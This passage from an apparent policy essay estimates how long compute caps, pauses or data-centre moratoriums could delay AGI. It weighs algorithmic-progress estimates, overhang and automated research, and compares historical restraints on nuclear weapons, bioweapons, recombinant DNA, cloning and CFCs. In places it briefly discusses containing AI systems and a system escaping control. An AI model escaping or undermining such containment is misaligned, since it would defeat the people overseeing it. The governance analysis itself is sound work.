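Here k is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used, since Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

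The two highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. For each score on a general index of AI ability, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that score and measures how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60. The post's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance of being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

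Tracking records in this way is simple, but a few unusual models can distort the result. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* estimated a twofold gain a year at one score level and a 30,000-fold gain at another. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high estimates. Removing both lowered the average gain to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. He still thought the estimates were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests.

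Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a central estimate of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. With that estimate, the cap in the example would hold for four years, with a range from 2.4 to 13 years.

A controlled experiment found that efficiency improved much more slowly, by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the cap in the example would hold for 20 years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. But the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's cap, and the experiment left out synthetic data (text written by AI) and reinforcement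 learning.

Agreement between some of the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that all imply a halving every six to eight months, but one is a guess by Amodei and another is based on the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

### Copying an old ability and reaching a new one

MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. This is easier than achieving it first, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

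That 3% doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could legally exceed the limit to train a more capable teacher, so developers would have nothing to copy once they had caught up with the best existing models. Values of 16 or 60 are therefore probably too high for the last stretch to AGI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this view, finding that advances at the frontier have come mainly from more compute and that better techniques have helped weaker models most.

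The catch-up figures still matter if the cap is below existing models, as in the draft treaty. Suppose the 10,000-fold gap consists of a hundredfold gap between the cap and today's best models and another hundredfold gap between those models and AGI. Developers could close the first in 1.7 years by copying existing methods, at a g of 16. The second would take 4.2 years at a g of 3, for a total of 5.9 years. The higher values of g also apply to a cap in one country, where developers could keep learning from larger models trained abroad.

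### Gains that depend on scale

All the values of g above come from years when compute was growing quickly, and g could be much lower if that growth stopped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements one at a time on small models. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, though multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

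The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, experiments found it 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At the smallest scales, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold.

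If developers can't increase compute, they can't get more of this kind of gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, a cap would delay AGI for longer than the table suggests.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. The earlier paper on language models attributed only about 20% of the total gain to the transformer, though it noted that this might be too low. Better data could also explain part of the progress, and its effect may not depend on scale in the same way.

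There is also good reason to think that developers would adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing. But it adds that researchers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Progress might then slow sharply at first and recover later.

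### Slower growth in compute

Limits on data centres or chip supplies would slow the growth of compute without setting a fixed ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on training compute and efficiency, and efficiency improves as companies spend more compute on experiments. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Combined with the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

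If human researchers contribute to progress as well, and companies keep hiring at the usual rate, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The delay to any milestone is

T × (1/s − 1)

where T is how many years away it would have been and s is the share of normal growth that remains. If AGI would have been two years away, halving the growth of compute delays it by two years, or by 1.6 years if researchers count.

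Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. The delays would be longer still if extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which they found weak evidence.

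A moratorium on new data centres would work the same way, but only after companies had finished the sites already under construction. A moratorium that halved the growth of compute from 2028 would delay AGI by a year and a half if AGI would otherwise have come in mid-2029, by seven years if it would have come in 2035, and not at all if it came in 2027. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development by replacing human researchers. If it can, the delays would be shorter.

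### Experiments, researchers and automated research

A cap on training runs leaves most experiments legal, because experiments are usually much smaller than the final run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked how many past advances researchers could have made under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think limits could delay progress more, because an idea that works only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers who can't run the large test might never discover how good it is.

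Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much each kind of limit would achieve. In the long run,

ln(g) = 0.95 × [0.33 × ln(e) + 0.67 × ln(r)]

where e is the yearly growth factor of experimental compute and r is that of research labour. The numbers are estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If experimental compute grows fivefold a year, like training compute, the example with a 10,000-fold gap comes out as follows:

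| Research conditions | g | Cap holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments grow fivefold a year, staff 1.6-fold | 2.2 | 11 years |
| The same, but staff numbers stop growing | 1.7 | 18 years |
| The same, but experimental compute stops growing | 1.3 | 31 years |
| Experimental compute stops growing, but AI makes research labour grow fivefold a year | 2.8 | 9 years |
| Experiments and AI research labour both grow fivefold a year | 4.6 | 6 years |

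The fivefold growth in AI labour is an invented figure, and efficiency growth would take time to settle at these rates. Still, the table shows why a cap on training runs works much better when combined with a limit on experiments, and that automated research could undo the benefit.

If AI makes research s times as fast, a cap lasts only 1/s as long. The AI Futures Project thinks AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If efficiency research everywhere sped up as much, the 8.4 years at a g of 3 would shrink to 4.9. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that efficiency research may be among the earlier kinds of intellectual work that AI automates. It may also be possible to automate the work of improving training data. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that AI researchers could try many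 collections of training data and keep the best.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would limit the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an economic model in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed. A 30-fold speedup would still reduce the 8.4 years to less than four months. A cap could last for years only if the shortage took effect much earlier or governments restricted what AI systems may research. Epoch AI's review leans towards a strong bottleneck but notes that the evidence is shaky.

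### Overhang

The overhang that a brake leaves behind depends on what the brake limits:

| Brake | What builds up |
|---|---|
| A company delays a release | Finished models |
| Governments stop large training runs | Chips, methods and data |
| Governments cap the size of training runs | Chips and data; methods are already in use, but larger runs make them more powerful |
| Governments stop new data centres | Methods, data and money, and some chips without a building |
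| Governments cap chip production | Methods and data |
| Governments cap chips and restrict research | Mainly data |

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring overhang by how much larger a training run could suddenly become. A pause delays AGI by its full length if a leading company then continues at its old rate, but hardly at all if the company catches up completely to where it would otherwise have been. According to the essay, the likely result is somewhere in between.

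How much effective compute jumps after a pause depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips. Normally, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If governments stopped all large training runs worldwide for five years, but companies kept buying chips at the old rate and research continued, the pause would cause no permanent loss of progress. The first training runs afterward could use about 760,000 times as much effective compute as those before the pause.

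But companies that couldn't train larger models might not keep buying so many chips. If their budgets stayed flat, the largest run they could afford would grow only as chips became cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. The net delay is

d × (1 − ln(u) / ln(15))

where d is the length of the pause and u is the yearly growth of unused resources. For a five-year pause, this gives:

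| During the pause | Jump at the end | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buying and research continue as before | 760,000-fold | About 0 |
| Chip budgets stay flat, research continues | 900-fold | 2.5 years |
| The stock of chips stays fixed, research continues | 240-fold | 3.0 years |
| The stock of chips stays fixed, research runs at half speed | 16-fold | 4.0 years |
| The stock of chips stays fixed, research stops | None | 5.0 years |

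These delays are somewhat too short, because developers couldn't use everything immediately. They would have to connect the chips, learn to manage much larger training runs, and wait months for each run to finish. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* expected progress to return to its earlier trend gradually and only partly.

There is little historical evidence for a large jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for other technologies that jumped back to their old trend after an interruption, and found none. The discussion of the post mentions partial exceptions, such as land speed records and perhaps the American navy between the world wars. But most of those technologies had no equivalent of AI chips, which companies would keep improving and buying to run existing models even if they couldn't train new ones.

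A jump would also be dangerous in itself, because developers might pass through several levels of ability in one step, with little time to find out how systems at each level behave. Supporters of a pause answer that governments could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it. After five years of chip buying at the old rate, the largest possible training run would be about 3,000 times bigger than before the pause, and a cap that rose tenfold a year would spread that increase over three and a half years. This only works if the agreement lasts until the end of that period, and it could collapse sooner if one country left.

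The other answer is to limit chip production, or to make only chips that can't train models, as the hardwired pause would. Either would still help if the agreement collapsed, because the extra training chips wouldn't have been made. But researchers could still find better methods, and in the table above those alone allow a 240-fold jump.

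## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show about containment

The estimates of delay all assume that people will keep to the limits they set. Since 1945, governments, companies and scientists have tried to limit several other powerful technologies, with results ranging from near-complete success to cheating on an enormous scale. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, finds the record so discouraging that containing AI looks impossible to him. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas think people hold back from valuable technologies more often than most people notice.

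### Why containment looks impossible to Suleyman

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar include closing a technology down in their definition of containment. In *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an extract from the book, Suleyman adds that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place.

They argue from history that almost every foundational technology, from ploughs to phones, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread all over the world. Inventors soon lose control of how people use their inventions. Thomas Edison wanted people to use his phonograph to record their thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified that most just wanted music.

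Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology to be even harder to contain. Both are useful for almost everything and improve extremely fast. They increasingly work without human direction, and a small group can do great damage with them. Countries compete to lead in them, companies expect huge profits, and researchers publish their results openly. Suleyman and Bhaskar therefore consider moratoriums unlikely, because it is hard to see what would persuade a country or company to give up so much power on its own.

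Failing to contain these technologies could be disastrous too. Somebody might use them to cause a catastrophe, and governments might try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time. Suleyman and Bhaskar think giving up new technology wouldn't avoid disaster either, because stagnant societies tend to collapse. They conclude that containment doesn't look possible and yet "must be possible", and they propose ten steps towards it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the first two are an "Apollo program" for AI and biological safety, and audits of the safety measures.

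The need for containment is not evidence that it can work. The historical argument is also partly circular, because people call a technology foundational only after it has spread, which leaves out any that governments stopped early. The argument is about whether a technology eventually spreads, while a forecaster wants to know when. A technology that reached every country after a twenty-year delay would still fit the book's pattern, but a delay that long would greatly change any AGI forecast.

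### How his position has moved

When his book came out, Suleyman saw no real harm from AI yet but preferred to act too early and slow some innovation, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Two years later, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a new Microsoft team to build superintelligence and admitted that nobody he had met in companies, safety research or policy had a reassuring answer to how people would keep such a system safe.

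His own answer is to build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy. He expects these to be easier to control than one system that can do everything. He concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster, so his plan works only if other companies and governments cooperate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes his promise that Microsoft won't continue with a system that could "run away from us".

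The attack on Hugging Face made Microsoft's AI chief more willing to talk about a joint slowdown. In The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, he calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that the laboratories should now coordinate. He said in an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would include telling third parties how capable their models are. In the same week he defended the debate about slowing down as responsible, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for "deliberate pacing", as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Latest Tech Giant Calling for Slower AI Development* reports.

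Suleyman, who once called moratoriums unlikely, now supports something in that direction. But he has also changed how he uses the word "containment". When he urged companies in January 2026 to put containment before alignment, according to LatestLY, he mostly meant controlling the systems themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* lists the measures he has in mind: less autonomy, limits on which tools a model can use, and keeping it inside its intended environment. These measures confine a system but don't solve the book's original problem, the spread of the technology to others.

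### The case that restraint is ordinary

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the view that technological development is inevitable. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

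She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year.

Grace thinks cooperation is sometimes possible without a world government. Hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If developers believed that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, they would have just as little reason to build it. But they would first have to agree about the danger, and a single developer who thought the AI was safe could still build it with enough chips.

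Her most useful point for forecasting is that people tend to treat any limit that can't last forever as if it caused no delay. A rule that some companies evade, or a treaty that collapses after eight years, can still delay AGI.

The list of examples is less convincing than that point. Medical regulation works because a company can't sell a drug without approval, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research without selling it. Chemists neglected penicillin because few of them saw its value, whereas investors are investing heavily in AI.

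Maas has collected many more examples. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes dozens, and elsewhere he puts his list at about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. In one, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In another, the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s, the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

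Maas admits that the reasons for these decisions vary. Some governments ran out of money, some officials were fighting each other, and risks, treaties or public pressure were the main reason in only a few cases. He also thinks AI lacks several things that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products, or a single institution controlling the whole technology.

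### Which cases people remember

Both sides are working from a biased sample, because weapons that were built appear in history books, while one that a committee rejected in 1958 may be recorded in a single archive or not at all. Maas argues that this makes people underestimate how common restraint is. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

Technologies are sometimes abandoned because of their practical limits. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early 1900s partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but batteries were also heavy and gave cars a short range. If, hypothetically, 140 of his 160 cases had similar practical explanations, the remaining 20 would be a much weaker argument for restraint.

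The successes are biased in the opposite direction. Governments have found it easiest to renounce technologies they didn't want much, so a list of renounced technologies makes restraint look easier than it would be for one they prized. A fair test would start with every technology that somebody seriously proposed, estimate what each was worth at the time, and count how many of them people held back. No such list exists, so the best substitute is to look closely at a few well-documented cases, including some technologies that governments badly wanted.

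### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for placing atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage the world's uranium and every dangerous plant, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic weapons, would give up its bombs once the system was working.

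The Soviet Union wanted those steps in the opposite order, with the Americans destroying their bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto and distrusted inspectors on its territory. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year and never limited anything. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this failure. One of them, Boudreaux, argues that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China could raise the same objection to an American plan that capped AI while America was ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan in detail, are more hopeful. They conclude from how seriously governments took it that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. They are right, but the opportunity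 in 1946 lasted only about six months, and nobody managed to use it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required much less. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and got help with civil nuclear energy in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the uranium and plutonium at declared sites. This method failed to detect a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran until its defeat in the 1991 war, and the agency then asked members for wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

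In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, so roughly 22 to 29 of them produced no weapons or, in South Africa's case, ended with the government dismantling its bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain all of this, since allies such as West Germany and Japan also decided they didn't need their own nuclear weapons because the United States protected them.

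Four countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is an average of one every fourteen years. Only North Korea was a member at any point while developing its bomb, and it announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the strongest evidence against Suleyman's pattern, because these weapons are enormously valuable to an army. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries that didn't have them and left the leading nuclear powers free to build thousands more. It is therefore a better precedent for keeping AI from spreading to more countries, as export controls try to do, than for stopping the companies at the frontier.

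### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans all its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The country gave up little, because germs are hard to control on a battlefield and it could deter its enemies with nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to the programme.

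One of the two most important members cheated for almost twenty years, and the others had no reliable way to find out. Members later tried to negotiate inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. Inspectors of data centres would face a similar problem.

Most countries seem to have kept their promise anyway, perhaps because they saw little military use for such weapons.

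### Scientists who stopped themselves

#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some of them worried about creating a dangerous germ by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments.

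Nobody inspected the laboratories during those seven months. The pause relied on a small community whose members knew each other, needed public grants and could gain credit for a discovery only by publishing it. It ended on schedule because the scientists could agree on what would make the work safe, and they met that condition. Governments relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

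AI companies have borrowed some of this, including matching precautions to danger. But they don't need public grants, and they can profit from a discovery without publishing it. The first biotechnology companies were just starting when the pause ended, so Berg and his colleagues never had to persuade investors to wait.

#### Cloning and editing embryos

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies, and the United Nations called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005. The United States still has no federal ban. Yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person in almost thirty years, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. The risk of deformed babies, widespread disgust and low demand have discouraged much of the cloning that inspectors would otherwise have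 to stop.

Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because the changes pass to later generations and could in principle prevent inherited diseases. In 2015, scientists at an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV.

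A journalist, not an inspector, exposed He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment after finding the trial's documents in a Chinese registry. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not raised the alarm publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a gene-edited baby outside his experiment.

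Grace uses this case to show that countries can hold back without a formal agreement, even from something that might make them more competitive. It is a fair example, but the benefits of editing a child's genes would take decades to appear, while a better AI model would bring benefits much sooner. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can also usually screen embryos instead.

#### Mirror life

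Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had been working towards creating a mirror bacterium, warned that one could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that the organism would be safe.

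The request has held for two years, but that proves little, since the scientists who made it thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. It is more interesting that they spoke up before there were any products and before companies or armies had a stake in the work. The request also leaves chemists free to make useful mirror-image molecules for drugs, which doesn't require a living cell. To act as early, AI researchers would have had to agree on a similar request in about 2010, when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

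### Nuclear power

Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 turned many voters against nuclear power. Governments limited it with licences and safety rules, and some, such as Italy's and Germany's, closed every plant. American regulators approved no new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in 2023.

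Few restraints have slowed such a valuable industry for as long as those on nuclear power, and it is easy to check whether somebody is running a power station. But fear only partly explains the slowdown. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because reactors had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China has built dozens.

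The restraint on nuclear power also came after the invention, so it limited only the building of more reactors. Countries that refused nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. Restrictions on data centres are the closest parallel in AI. They could make AI scarce and expensive in some places for decades, yet hardly delay AGI if one country kept building.

### The ozone layer

Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Suleyman cites the damage from CFCs as an example of harm that no manufacturer intended. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting production. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers and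 repaired much of the damage.

A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the biggest, could expect to sell the substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to change over. Anyone with the right instruments could also check the result by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

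The cheating did only limited damage because the ozone layer can tolerate small illicit emissions. A halt to AGI development might not withstand even one violation, because a secret project that succeeded would end the delay. If the resulting system escaped control, tightening enforcement afterwards would not fix the problem.

### The cases beside AI

| Technology | Who could build it | Value | Would others see a violation? | Substitutes | Earlier disaster |
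|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | One country, with others following | Enormous military value | Probably not without inspectors | None | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1970 | A few dozen countries | Enormous military value | Tests yes, secret plants sometimes | An ally's protection | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Biological weapons | Many countries | Doubtful military value | Rarely | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Japan's germ attacks on China in the Second World War |
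| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Large commercial value, still unproven | Only on publication | Safer experiments | None |
| Cloned or edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Small market, no clear military use | Often only after a birth | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | None |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Small | Probably not | Mirror-image molecules made by chemists | None |
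| Nuclear power | Dozens of countries | Large commercial value | Yes | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima |
| CFCs | A few large producers | Moderate commercial value | Yes, in the atmosphere | Other gases | The ozone hole |
| AGI | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Enormous commercial and military value | Large sites yes, software and small sites rarely | Existing AI, for many uses | No mass deaths; the Hugging Face attack |

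None of the cases in the table matches AGI. Restraints that lasted applied to technologies with limited value, good substitutes or both, except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the most powerful countries keep their nuclear weapons. A disaster seems to help but is neither necessary nor sufficient, since biologists stopped twice without one and the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima.

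### What AI has in its favour, and what it doesn't

Limits on frontier AI would be easier to enforce because the supply of advanced chips passes through even fewer companies than CFCs did, and frontier training needs sites that are hard to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, whereas uranium enrichment equipment has no such single supplier. The people who could build a frontier model today also work for a handful of companies, and customers could keep the AI they already have under such limits.

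Profit is the most obvious obstacle to a halt. DuPont could make money by selling a replacement for CFCs, but AI companies have promised their investors AGI, which a halt would forbid. AGI's possible military value makes a halt even harder. None of the cases in the table involves a limit that bound the leading countries on a technology with both a large commercial market and great military value.

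AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that steals a bomb design still needs years to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas a finished AI model is a file that can be copied immediately. If somebody published a dangerous model, no treaty could undo the release, and *The Closing Window* predicts that governments would then have to bring even small groups of chips into monitored sites.

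The cost of training AI is also falling much faster than the cost of enriching uranium did. After eighty years, enriching enough uranium for a bomb still requires the resources of a government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. A limit on AI would therefore have to become stricter over time, whereas the nuclear treaty could stay roughly as strict for half a century.

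Barnett and Scher concede in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that history offers no perfect analogy for a halt, and they expect AI to need more monitoring than other technologies because its equipment has many harmless uses. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. That seems right for a halt meant to last decades, because counting missiles was easier than working out what a chip has computed, and because companies can profit from using chips to answer customers' questions, a commercial use that missiles lacked.

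Delaying AGI by a few years would require much less containment than stopping it permanently, because even the least successful bans took time to fail. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one new country has acquired nuclear weapons every fourteen years on average, although the first did so after only four years. If a halt to AGI failed as slowly, it would still cause a long delay.

The larger difficulty may be starting soon enough. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and 25 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The biologists took about a year to get from their first formal discussion of the danger, in the summer of 1973, to Berg's letter. The AI Futures Project thinks AGI could well exist by the start of 2028 if nobody slows down, which leaves roughly the same amount of time from December 2026. But Berg had to convince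 a few hundred scientists who had little money at stake, while advocates of a pause in AI would have to convince AI researchers' employers and two governments.
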